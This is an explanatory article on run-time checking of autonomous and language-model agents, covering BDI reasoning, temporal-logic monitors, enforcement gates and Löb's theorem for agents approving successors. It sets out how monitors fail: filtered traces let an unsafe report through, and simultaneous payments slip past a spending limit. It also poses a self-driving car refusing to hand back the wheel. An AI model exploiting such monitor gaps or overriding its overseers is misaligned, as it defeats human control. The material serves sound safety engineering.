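# Autonomous agents that check their own decisions at run time against goals and norms

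## What it means for an agent to check its own decisions

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention. Planetary rovers, unmanned aircraft and share-trading software all fit this definition to some degree, and so do language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses actions such as searching a database or sending an email. Engineers test these systems before release, and for a few of them they prove mathematically that the software will decide as intended. But once a system is in use, a sensor may drift or a regulation may change, and the tests and proofs may no longer match the conditions it operates in. Run-time checking is meant to catch bad decisions at that stage. While the system operates, a component checks what the system is doing, or is about to do, against its goals and the rules that bind it. That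 component can be a separate program or the decision-maker itself.

### Automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems

A thermostat reacts to its surroundings but makes no decisions worth checking. In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, a book on proving properties of agent software, Dennis and Fisher distinguish automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems. An automatic system follows a script. An adaptive system adjusts its behaviour through continuous feedback, which control engineers describe with differential equations. Their example is a legged robot that walks in a straight line over tarmac, ice and sand, taking shorter steps on the ice and lifting its legs higher on the sand. They call it adaptive rather than autonomous because it cannot leave the line to examine something interesting. An autonomous robot could, because its next move depends on its goals as well as on the ground.

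Automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems differ in where decisions are made. The designer of an automatic machine makes them all in advance. In an adaptive machine, the designer picks a feedback rule and the environment determines the rest. An autonomous system chooses between courses of action itself, while it is running. Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018) add in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that such a system may judge its sensors inaccurate and stop following them, whereas a simple feedback loop keeps responding to whatever input it receives.

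Dennis and Fisher concede that the line is often hard to draw without looking at how engineers built the system, and most working systems share control with a person. PACT, a scale common in aerospace, runs from level 0, where a human does everything except the operation itself, to level 5, full autonomy. At level 4a the system acts if the human approves, while at 4b it acts unless the human objects. At higher levels a person has less chance of stopping a bad decision, so the machine has to do more of its own checking.

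The agent is the part of the system that chooses what to do. It depends on cameras, motor controls and image-recognition software, but these are not part of it.

### The BDI agent and its reasoning cycle

Checking a decision is much easier if the agent stores it in a readable form. A BDI agent does this, unlike a neural network that turns camera images straight into motor commands. Programmers give a BDI agent explicit beliefs (what it takes to be true), desires (long-term goals) and intentions (goals it has committed to and is now pursuing).

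*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) makes an engineering case for giving software beliefs, desires and intentions, using the example of a system that sequences aircraft arrivals. The system gets wind readings only from some aircraft at some times, so it has to store what it has learned. These stored facts are its beliefs, and each can be as simple as a variable or a row in a database. Its desires are its objectives, which may conflict. It also needs intentions, because working out the best landing sequence takes time and the wind can change meanwhile. If the system recalculated at every step, it might never act, but if it never recalculated, it might follow a sequence that no longer suited the wind. It therefore stores its current choice as an intention and reconsiders it only when something significant changes.

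Take a search-and-rescue robot that comes across rubble in a damaged building. Its reasoning cycle runs like this:

1. The camera delivers an image, recognition software labels part of it, and the agent adds a belief: rubble at the east door.
2. The new belief counts as an event. The agent searches its library of plans, which programmers wrote beforehand, for any that this event triggers, and finds two. One plan marks the rubble on a map and steers around it. The other lifts the rubble and carries it away.
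3. Each plan has a guard, a condition on the agent's goals and beliefs. The marking plan requires the goal of mapping the building, and the lifting plan requires the goal of clearing a route. The robot's goal today is to map, so only the marking plan passes.
4. The agent adopts that plan as an intention. (If several plans had passed, a selection rule would pick one.)
5. The agent carries out the next step of the intention, usually a command to the motors, and goes back to its sensors.

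If the same robot has the goal of clearing a route, the same image leads it to lift the rubble. A bystander who watched it move rubble one day and drive round it the next would see no reason for the change. The reason is the robot's goal, which is stored in memory where another program can read it.

A run-time check is useful only if the agent can change what it does in response to the result. How readily the agent drops an intention is a design choice. Rao and Georgeff describe a blindly committed agent, which refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. If the robot were built this way and its microphone picked up a voice halfway through a lift, it would keep lifting. Their single-minded agent lets new beliefs cancel an intention, and their open-minded agent lets new desires do so as well.

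### Goals, norms and specifications

A goal is a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about. A norm is a legal, safety, ethical or policy rule about what the agent must, may or must not do. For example, a robot might have the goal of mapping a building. The norm "Do not lift rubble that has a person under it" applies whatever the robot's goal is.

For a machine to check a norm, someone has to turn it into a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Specifications often use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. One version for the robot would be:

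*always ( believes(person under rubble) → not intends(lift rubble) )*

The arrow means "if … then", and both conditions refer to entries in the agent's own memory.

Verification is any process of checking a system against its specification. Validation checks whether the system meets the real need. A firefighting robot can pass verification but fail validation if its specification omits something every firefighter knows. Formal verification uses mathematical proof. Model checking is an automatic kind of formal verification that examines every possible execution of a program or of a model of it. Runtime verification examines only the current execution. A monitor reads the trace, which is the sequence of events or states so far, and returns a verdict on the specification.

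Runtime enforcement goes further and blocks, replaces or delays an action so that no violation occurs. The system then needs a fallback for when a check fails, such as stopping, landing or handing control to a person. Fallbacks can be dangerous too. In their book, Dennis and Fisher imagine a convoy of self-driving cars in which a driver asks for the wheel back, and the car calculates that returning it will very likely cause an accident. They leave open whether the car should refuse. Blocking can also keep an agent from finishing its work. A robot that never moves never breaks a rule, so a fair score for an agent under enforcement is its safe success rate, the share of tasks it completes correctly and without breaking the specification.

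### Questions a self-aware system should be able to answer

Researchers call a system self-aware when it holds and uses a model of its own goals, choices, abilities and limits. In *Self-awareness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Esterle, Dutt and colleagues (2023) emphasise a loop that feeds information about the system back into its behaviour, and state that self-awareness in this sense does not require subjective experience or sentience. *Self-awareness for autonomous systems*, a 2020 special issue of the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, lists the abilities expected of such a system, including detecting when the behaviour it observes differs from the behaviour it inferred from its models.

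In *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher (2020) approach self-checking through agents that expose their intentions. How much this helps a system check itself depends on the questions it has to answer, which range from "what am I trying to do?" to "am I acting legally and ethically?" A program can answer some of these questions by looking at its own state, but others need evidence that its state does not contain.

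"What am I trying to do?" is among the easier questions for an agent to answer about itself. A BDI agent looks up its stored intentions, and the answer is reliable because those same intentions drive its behaviour.

Questions about an agent's reasons are nearly as easy to answer. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste drums. While travelling from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, the rover registers an obstacle and diverts to Waypoint C. When the operator asks why, an explainer component retrieves the sensor reading, the belief the agent formed from it and the plan that belief triggered. This explains the decision accurately even if the rover mistook a shadow for an obstacle.

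An inspector might also ask why the rover *can't* go to Waypoint X. The explainer would have the agent "dry-run" the instruction, reasoning about it without moving, and report which condition failed. In this case, X is closer to a drum than the rules permit. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built this design, and they expect it to require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle.

Inspection alone cannot fully answer the question "what am I able to do?" The agent also needs a self-model, a description of its own components, abilities and current condition. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposes one that lists what must hold before each action and what should hold afterwards. But an arm can weaken while its description stays the same, so the agent has to compare the description with the results of its actions. Fisher, Collins and colleagues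 give the example of a sensor that should report 20 times a second. If the rate falls to 10, the agent can infer a fault and switch to other sensors or notify the operator. A sensor that reports at the right rate but has lost its calibration is harder to detect, because the agent needs some idea of what plausible data look like.

"Am I acting legally and ethically?" is the hardest question for the agent to answer. Given its beliefs, the program can check whether its intention breaks a rule in its memory, but it cannot check by introspection whether those beliefs are true, what the action will lead to, or whether the programmers' rules accurately represent the law.

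### Three places for a check

The norm about people under rubble can be applied at three points. The first is before deployment, when engineers can check the design, for instance by running a model checker over the agent's program. This covers every execution of the program and does not slow the agent down at run time.

Engineers can also place a monitor outside the agent, between its commands and the gripper. Such a monitor works even when nobody can read the agent's internal state, as is usually the case with a language model. But it can check only the data it receives. It cannot evaluate a formula about beliefs and intentions unless the agent publishes them, so it may have to use a cruder rule about lift commands and heat readings. If the monitor has its own heat sensor, though, it can catch a mistake that the agent cannot detect.

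The remaining place for the check is inside the agent, as a step in its reasoning before it acts on an intention. If the agent finds that its plan is forbidden, it can look for another, whereas an external monitor may only be able to stop the arm. The weakness is that the check uses the same beliefs as the decision, so an agent that wrongly believes nobody is under the rubble chooses to lift and then approves its own choice.

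There is some dispute about whether ordinary BDI reasoning counts as self-checking. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish deliberation, or thinking out a decision, from reflection, which places the deliberating agent in a wider context. Their simplest reflective agent uses models of itself and others to work out the consequences of a proposed action, and can block it. One advantage is that when the rules change, the agent only has to test its proposals against the new rules, not relearn how to decide. More advanced versions learn the models from experience, propose several courses of action, and put the models into new forms.

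By that standard, the rubble robot deliberates but does not reflect. Lewis and Sarkadi say, though, that BDI architectures "do not exclude" reflection. Esterle and colleagues, including Lewis, later summarised the argument as saying that BDI architectures cannot reflect at all, which is a stronger claim. The original, milder wording seems right. An agent can test a plan against a fixed list of norms with little more than guards and a dry run, but noticing that the list no longer fits the situation requires a good deal more, which the basic reasoning cycle does not provide.

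### A short history

The survey *BDI Agent Architectures* traces the BDI model to the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 work and to the Procedural Reasoning System, an implementation from the same year. By 1995, Rao and Georgeff were testing an air-traffic system, OASIS, at Sydney airport.

Autonomic computing developed a similar loop to address a different problem. In 2001 IBM warned that computing installations were becoming too complex for people to manage, and Kephart and Chess (2003) described systems that would manage themselves according to an administrator's goals. A diagram in IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005) shows a manager that monitors, analyses, plans and executes using a shared store of knowledge. The aim was to reduce administrators' work, with little attention to law or ethics.

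According to *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016), early researchers in agent verification translated programs in AgentSpeak, a BDI language, into forms that existing model checkers could read. Dennis and colleagues then built a language, Gwendolen, on software meant for model checking agent programs. The paper also proposes running a probabilistic model checker during operation to help the agent choose, which makes a design-time tool part of the agent.

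### A proof concerns a model

Suppose a model checker has established the formula above for the rubble robot, so that in no execution does the agent intend to lift while believing that someone is underneath. To guarantee that the robot never lifts rubble off a person, two more things must hold. Whenever a person is under the rubble, the agent must believe it in time, and the gripper must lift only when the agent intends it to. These are environment assumptions, claims about the world outside the agent's program on which the design-time proof depends. Dust on a lens can falsify the first and a stuck relay the second, and the robot can then hurt someone even though the proof is still valid. Rao and Georgeff noted that an agent's beliefs may rest on assumptions, about sensor accuracy for example, that are "sometimes violated in practice". A bigger model does not solve this problem because, as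 Fisher, Collins and colleagues argue, no finite model can accurately capture a continuous, uncertain world. Engineers can simplify the world and accept that the simplification is probably wrong somewhere, test very widely, or monitor the system as it runs. Monitoring can cover the assumptions as well as the agent's decisions, but only those assumptions that somebody has written down and that the available sensors can test.

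## What a monitor can conclude from a running system

Suppose an inspection drone has orders to return to base eventually, and after five minutes it is still flying. It hasn't carried out the order or broken it, and we can't tell from the flight data so far whether it will return. A model checker avoids this problem because the executions it examines include endless ones, but a monitor has only the unfinished execution under way. The theory of runtime verification deals with what a monitor can conclude from an unfinished execution.

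Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011) point out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that checking one trace of a system usually takes far less computation than checking all its possible traces.

### Three verdicts

Much of the theory uses linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe a sequence of moments. "Next p" means that p holds at the following moment. "Eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later moment, and "always p" means that p holds now and at every later moment. "p until q" means that q holds at some point and p holds at every moment before that.

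LTL formulas are about infinite traces, and a monitor only ever has a finite one. Bauer and colleagues therefore judge a finite trace by all the ways it could continue:

- The verdict is *satisfied* if every continuation satisfies the formula.
- The verdict is *violated* if no continuation satisfies it.
- Otherwise the verdict is *inconclusive*.

One argument against using only two verdicts is that they would mislead people, because a tester needs to distinguish a settled property from one that could still fail.

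Give the drone three requirements. The clearance rule is "do not enter the zone before clearance", or *(not enter) until clear*. The return rule is *eventually base*. The reporting rule is *always eventually report*, which means that at every moment there is another report still to come. Here is one flight with the monitor's verdict after each step:

| Step | Event | Clearance rule | Return rule | Reporting rule |
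|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes off | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 2 | sends a report | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 3 | receives clearance | satisfied | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 4 | enters the zone | satisfied | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 5 | lands at base | satisfied | satisfied | inconclusive |
| 6 | sends a report | satisfied | satisfied | inconclusive |

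The clearance rule is settled for good at step 3, because nothing the drone does later can put its entry before the clearance. If the drone had entered the zone at step 2 instead, the verdict would have been "violated", and a clearance at step 3 would not have changed it. The return rule stays open until the drone lands. A monitor can confirm this rule but can never report a violation, because a drone that is still out could return later.

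The monitor's verdict on the reporting rule is always "inconclusive". After step 6, or even after six million steps, the drone could go on reporting forever, which would satisfy the rule, or fall silent forever, which would violate it.

Software can build such a monitor from the formula. Bauer and colleagues translate the formula and its negation into two automata, which are state machines that read a trace one event at a time. They then discard every state from which the automaton cannot accept any infinite continuation of the trace. The monitor runs both automata on the trace. If an event leaves the formula's automaton with no state to move to, the verdict is "violated", and if this happens to the negation's automaton, the verdict is "satisfied". While both can still move, the verdict is "inconclusive". The monitor reports "violated" or "satisfied" as soon as the trace justifies it.

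The clearance monitor has only three states, but in the worst case a monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. When Bauer and colleagues tried the method on a standard collection of real specifications, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

### Safety, liveness and monitorability

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and any violation shows up in a finite trace that no continuation can repair. The clearance rule is a safety property. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. The return and reporting rules are both liveness properties, but a monitor can settle only the return rule, because a single landing satisfies it permanently. This makes the return rule a co-safety property as well, meaning that its satisfaction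 always shows up in a finite trace, while the reporting rule isn't one.

(Strictly, the clearance formula needs a small repair. "Until" in LTL requires clearance to arrive at some point, so a drone that circled outside the zone forever would break the formula while obeying the norm. Logicians have a "weak until" that drops this requirement, and with it the rule is a true safety property. The monitor is the same for both versions, because they differ only on infinite traces.)

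Bauer and colleagues use Pnueli and Zaks's definition of monitorability, under which a property is monitorable after a given trace if some continuation would still produce a firm verdict. The reporting rule fails this test from the first step, so monitoring it is a waste of effort.

Bauer and colleagues show that, contrary to popular belief, monitors are useful for more than safety properties. The monitorable properties include all safety and co-safety properties and some that are neither, such as "never enter the zone, and eventually return to base". This is not a safety property, because a drone that stayed outside the zone but never returned to base would violate it, though at no particular moment. It is not a co-safety property, because a drone that has returned to base could take off again and enter the zone. A monitor can still report a violation if the drone enters the zone, so the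 property is worth monitoring.

According to a figure cited in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020), 44% of the formulas that Bauer and colleagues examined fall outside the monitorable class. That is a large share, given that engineers wrote these specifications for practical use. The paper proposes a more finely graded semantics as a remedy.

A simpler remedy is to add a deadline. "Send a report at least every ten steps" is a safety property, and a monitor can flag a violation as soon as ten steps pass without a report. But someone has to choose the limit, and a drone that reports every eleven steps would violate it while still obeying the original rule, which set no deadline.

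Once a monitor reaches the firm verdict "violated", that verdict never changes, so the monitor provides no new information while the system keeps running. Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions*, call this *initial* monitoring, because the monitor always evaluates the formula from the start of the trace. In *recurrent* monitoring, it evaluates the formula afresh at the current position. For example, if a robot must keep its distance from objects, an initial monitor raises one alarm the first time the robot gets too close, while a recurrent monitor raises an alarm at every position where the robot is too close and stops when it backs away. Recurrent monitoring works best with formulas about the past, such as "if the drone is entering now, clearance came earlier", because the trace already contains the evidence and the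 monitor can always give a yes-or-no verdict.

### What the monitor has to observe

All of this assumes that the trace is complete and correct, but a monitor often receives a reduced version because sensors miss things or engineers filter out private or bulky data. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) works out exactly how much can be missing before the monitor's answers get worse. The paper presents AgenticRV, a framework that connects monitors to language-model agents and gives each monitor its own filtered stream of events.

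Let τ and τ′ be any two traces that could occur in the deployment. Write obs(τ) for what remains of τ after filtering, and b(τ) for the correct answer to the question the monitor is supposed to settle. The condition is:

*if obs(τ) = obs(τ′), then b(τ) = b(τ′)*

Ferrando proves that a monitor can always answer correctly from the filtered trace it observes if and only if all full traces that produce the same filtered trace have the same correct answer. If a monitor is always correct, it gives the same output for any two full traces with the same filtered version, so their correct answers must be the same. Conversely, if the condition holds, a lookup table can map each filtered trace to the correct answer of any full trace that produces it, since all of those traces have the same answer. This table is a monitor that is always right, although the theorem gives no practical way to compute it.

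Ferrando's test case shows how a filter can break the condition. In a small workflow, a report about an incident may go out only after approval for that same incident. Six of the test's eight attempts to send a report broke the workflow's rules. With full information, the monitors blocked those six and released the other two. Ferrando then erased the incident identifiers from the events that one monitor received, and it let an unsafe report through because it could no longer distinguish approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B from approval and a report for A. Hiding the approval events altogether made the monitor block both legitimate reports. These were constructed sequences, so they illustrate the theorem but can't be used to estimate how often a real agent would get past such a monitor.

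Filtering can also make a monitor misjudge how recently something happened. One of Ferrando's rules requires an approval within the last six steps, and the monitor counts only the events it receives. If a filter drops routine diagnostic events, the monitor can accept an approval that is more than six steps old.

A monitor that cannot distinguish a safe request from an unsafe one can refuse both. This prevents harm but also blocks useful work, and the monitor still lacks the information to tell the two apart.

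### Monitors that allow for missing information

Standard LTL monitors treat a fact that is absent from the trace as false. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) shows how this can lead to wrong verdicts, using a simulated rover that inspects barrels in a nuclear facility. The rover's monitor sometimes cannot distinguish a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or gamma radiation from alpha and beta. In the example, the first two barrels have cuts, there is gamma radiation at both, and at the second barrel the rover heads back to base for decontamination. The cuts and gamma readings don't reach the monitor, so it reports that the rover correctly moved on from an undamaged first barrel and that it later broke the rule against aborting a mission when there is no gamma radiation. Both verdicts are wrong, even though they are supposed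 to be final.

A monitor can avoid these errors by recording "known to be true" and "known to be false" as separate facts, and recording neither when it has no information. Ferrando and Malvone build such a monitor with six verdicts. Three are the familiar ones. The fourth is "undefined", which means that the available information will never decide the matter. The other two are partial verdicts, "unknown, but it will never be violated" and "unknown, but it will never be satisfied", where "never" refers to what the monitor can establish. The rover's false "satisfied" and false "violated" become the two partial verdicts, and the rover could respond by taking another picture.

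Ferrando and Malvone also prove that whenever this monitor returns "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with complete information would return the same verdict, because the reduced trace leaves facts out but never reverses them. The proof does not apply if the trace contains a falsehood, such as when a camera reports a cut where there is none.

Sometimes a monitor can get the missing information by using more resources, such as battery power for another sensor. Ferrando and Malvone call a monitor *rational* if it chooses what to observe within a resource limit. It scores each piece of information by how much it bears on the formula, then solves a knapsack problem to find the set with the highest total score that fits within the limit.

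In one example, the monitor has a budget of 3 units. Distinguishing cuts from rust takes 2 units, and distinguishing the types of radiation takes 3. The formula is true if either of two conditions holds, one about cuts and one about gamma radiation, so the monitor needs evidence against both to report a violation. A monitor that chooses only once what to distinguish can't get both within the budget. A *reactive* monitor chooses again after every two steps. It first distinguishes the types of radiation, finds gamma radiation at a barrel, and drops that half of the formula. It then uses its budget to distinguish cuts from rust with the camera, finds a cut, and reports a violation. It would have missed the violation in the reverse order, so a good result depends on the heuristic scoring rule that decides what to distinguish first.

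### Predicting violations

A three-valued monitor reports a violation as soon as no continuation can avoid one, but without knowledge of the system, it has to treat almost any continuation as possible. Suppose engineers add the assumptions that the drone needs two steps to stop and that a clearance takes at least three steps to arrive. If the drone is one step from the zone and flying toward it, and nobody has requested clearance, every continuation that fits these assumptions breaks the clearance rule, so the monitor can report the violation before the drone enters the zone.

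Kallwies and colleagues show how to build recurrent monitors that use assumptions like these and tolerate unknown inputs. Their monitors can also give the number of steps until the nearest violation, which they suggest would be useful for preventive action. But if every continuation that the assumptions allow ends in a violation, only something outside the assumptions, such as an emergency parachute, can prevent it. The prediction may also be wrong if an assumption is false.

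A monitor can warn earlier if it uses probabilities. Ferrando describes ProbGuard, which learns a probabilistic model of an agent's executions and intervenes when it predicts a safety risk, while a safe continuation is still possible. A risk estimate is less certain than a verdict, so the monitor will stop some executions that would have ended well and miss some that end badly. The balance between these errors depends on the threshold the engineers set.

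### Enforcing a property by stopping the system

Some monitors can also stop the system. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) showed that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a program's steps and terminating the program when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way.

His argument starts from the fact that such a mechanism observes only one execution, so the policy has to judge each execution by itself. This excludes some policies on information leaks, because whether one value reveals another depends on what would have happened in other executions. The mechanism also has no information about the future, so it cannot allow an unacceptable trace on the chance that later steps will make it acceptable, since the program might end there. Finally, any rejection happens after a finite number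 of steps. A policy that fits these constraints is a safety property, which means that it excludes executions because of something bad in a finite trace.

So a halting monitor can enforce the clearance rule by stopping the drone at the boundary, but it can't enforce the return rule, because stopping the drone mid-mission would prevent it from returning.

Some safety properties are also unenforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. Time keeps passing after a mechanism halts the program, so halting can't prevent the violation. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, the rule becomes enforceable, because a halted program takes no more steps. Basin and colleagues (2012) distinguish the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, and use this distinction to give exact conditions for enforceability.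 For a physical robot, the actions the mechanism can only observe would include most weather events and most of what other people do.

### Editing and replacing actions

Halting the whole program is a crude way for a monitor to respond. *More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors that can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert actions of their own, and shows that they can enforce every policy that a halting monitor can, and some that it cannot.

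This result is compatible with Schneider's conclusion that letting monitors substitute an acceptable step for a forbidden one would not enlarge the class of enforceable policies. The substitution he considered takes place at the moment of violation, whereas an editing monitor can hold an action back before anything has gone wrong. In Schneider's example, a shop should serve every customer who pays. A halting monitor can keep the shop from doing anything else after it takes the money, but it can't make the shop deliver. An editing monitor can hold the payment until the shop delivers, then release both. If the shop never delivers, the payment never goes through, so the rule still holds.

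A monitor can easily hold back a payment because a payment is only a message. A drone's braking command is useless if it comes late, so in robots it is more practical to replace an action immediately than to hold it back. "Shields", for example, swap a learning agent's unsafe action for a safe one.

### Attempts, effects and the conditions for prevention

Ferrando separates an attempt from its effect when judging whether a blocked request counts as a violation, and warns that confusing the two can leave an agent unable to act. Suppose a language-model agent asks to repair a server without approval, and the monitor blocks the request. If the specification is "no unapproved request is ever made", the agent has permanently violated it by making the request. A monitor that blocks whenever the verdict is "violated" will then refuse everything the agent does afterwards, including approved repairs.

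Engineers sometimes want this, for instance when a bad request should end the whole task. Otherwise they need what Ferrando calls a recoverable gate, which checks whether the *current* request is permitted given the relevant history. The rejected attempt stays in the audit record but does not count as something that happened to the server. Resetting the monitor after each rejection instead can erase approvals and revocations that later decisions depend on.

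Ferrando then gives conditions under which blocking is guaranteed to prevent harm. Let *u* be the sequence of effects completed so far and *x* the effect now waiting for permission. Let *L* be the set of acceptable sequences. *L* describes a safety property, so it contains the empty sequence, and every initial part of an acceptable sequence is acceptable too. There are four conditions:

1. Every effect passes through a gate that can hold it back.
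2. The gate handles effects one at a time, so that it checks *x* against the true *u*.
3. The gate rejects *x* whenever *u* followed by *x* is not in *L*, and the system waits for its decision.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate, really does stop the effect.

Under these conditions, the completed effects always form an acceptable sequence. The proof is by induction. The sequence starts empty, and the empty sequence is in *L*. If the gate blocks a request, *u* does not change, so it stays in *L*. If the gate releases *x*, then *u* followed by *x* is in *L*, because the gate would otherwise have blocked *x*.

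The logic is simple, but the four conditions are hard to meet. Schneider had already warned about the first. A rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the engineers have found every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". He also required that the program be unable to tamper with the monitor. The third condition fails if the verdict arrives after the action, and the fourth fails if the designers let requests through whenever the monitor times out.

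The second condition is easy to overlook when an agent does several things at once. An agent with a spending limit of £100 might submit two payments of £60 at the same moment. If the gate checks each of them against a history in which the agent has spent nothing, it approves both, and the agent spends £120. To prevent this, the gate has to check and release each payment as a single operation before it checks the next. Keeping an accurate log of the payments in order doesn't prevent the overspending.

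## Whether a system can certify its own reasoning

A gate that checks every payment protects a spending limit only if the gate itself works correctly. The same is true of any monitor, and of any agent that checks its own plans. Logicians have known since the 1950s that a system cannot, at least in the most natural way, prove once that its own reasoning is reliable and rely on that proof from then on.

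### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system of reasoning that can do at least ordinary arithmetic, and write □X for "T can prove X". T can express such statements about itself, because a proof is a finite string of symbols and arithmetic can encode strings as numbers. The general rule "whatever I prove is true" then becomes a list of statements □X → X, one for every X. Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives in nearly this form, is:

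*if T ⊢ (□X → X), then T ⊢ X*

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only when T already proves X. If T contained this rule for every X, it would contain □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by the theorem it would prove 0 = 1. So a consistent T cannot contain the rule for every X.

The proof needs three conditions, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions. If T proves A, it also proves □A. T proves that if it can prove both "A → B" and A, it can prove B. And T proves □A → □□A. The proof also needs a self-referring sentence L, equivalent to □L → X, or "if T can prove this sentence, then X". The argument then runs as follows:

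1. Assume that T proves □X → X.
2. If T could prove L, it could prove □L → X, because L amounts to that. It could also prove □L, and so it could prove X. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □X.
3. Combining steps 1 and 2, T proves □L → X.
4. But that is what L amounts to, so T proves L.
5. T therefore proves □L as well, and with step 3 it proves X.

The same argument works if □ means "the agent believes" and the three conditions still hold. KD45, a standard logic of belief, satisfies them and adds an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. That axiom is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so the logic becomes inconsistent if it allows sentences like L. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* finds the same problem in several other logics of knowledge and belief, and proposes two replacements that avoid it. The rubble robot avoids this problem because its beliefs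 are entries such as "rubble at the east door", and none refers to itself.

### Agents that approve their successors

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied Löb's theorem to agents that rewrite their own code or build replacements. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes their "tiling agents" problem as one in which an agent tries to make sure it can trust its future selves to help with its goals.

Suppose an agent acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, and is deciding whether to switch on a successor with the same policy. The agent can't inspect the successor's proofs in advance, because the successor will meet situations nobody has foreseen. The agent therefore needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If the successor also reasons in T, each instance of this guarantee has the form □X → X. By Löb's theorem, an agent that could prove all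 these instances could prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. So the agent can't approve even an exact copy of itself on these grounds.

An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker logic. If T⁺ is T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true, an agent that reasons in T⁺ can approve a successor that reasons in T, but that successor can approve only something weaker still. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions of an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to their work, suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then needs to accept only the second's judgement about a particular action, which is an easier problem. For an agent that modifies itself,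 this could mean preventing it from changing some parts of its code.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a probabilistic form of self-trust as a partial way around the obstacle, but its own approach provides only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) discusses Löb's theorem alongside Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Rice's theorem still permits a checker that approves only the changes it can prove safe, though such a checker will refuse some good ones.

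### What a single check requires

None of this prevents an ordinary run-time check. A monitor can confirm that a six-event flight broke the clearance rule by running an automaton over the six events. A program can confirm a given proof by testing whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Both checks end after finitely many steps, and neither uses the general rule □X → X. Löb's theorem blocks the agent with a successor from giving blanket approval in advance, but the agent could still check each proof the successor submitted before letting the action go ahead.

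*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) presents a monitor for language-model agents that share data. One agent may read a value twice and get different answers because another agent changed it in between. Such an anomaly is a property of a completed history, so a program can decide from the trace whether it occurred. This made possible a machine-checked proof that the monitor flags all the anomalies in its specification and nothing else.

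### Programs that fail together

A checker that avoids self-reference is still useless if it goes wrong whenever the agent does. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two components fail for the same reason. Suppose an agent proposes an unsafe action once in 1,000 decisions and its checker misses one unsafe action in 100. If these errors are independent, one decision in 100,000 ends in an unsafe action. But if half of the unsafe proposals come from a false belief that the checker shares, the checker misses at least that half, and at least one decision in 2,000 ends in an unsafe action.

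The best-known experiment on the subject concerns N-version programming, in which programmers write several versions of a program separately and a voter takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs that students wrote from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the 241 values each program produced per case with those of a heavily tested reference program.

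Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the failures were independent, about 126 such cases would have been expected from the programs' individual failure rates. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and the threshold for rejecting independence at the 99% level was 2.33.

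The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. In a preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities, so studying at the same university can't be the whole explanation.

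Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small for real diversity, and they cited a UCLA experiment in which identical faults were rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that they followed Avizienis's published definition of the method. They add that the UCLA papers counted identical faults but reported no test of whether failures coincided, which matters because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cite a NASA-led experiment on 20 programs from four universities, which had one of the critics on its team and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

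That account comes from one side of the dispute. Years later, Cai, Lyu (one of the critics) and Vouk still called fault correlation a "debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. On independence itself, though, the critics offered no measurements that contradict the result.

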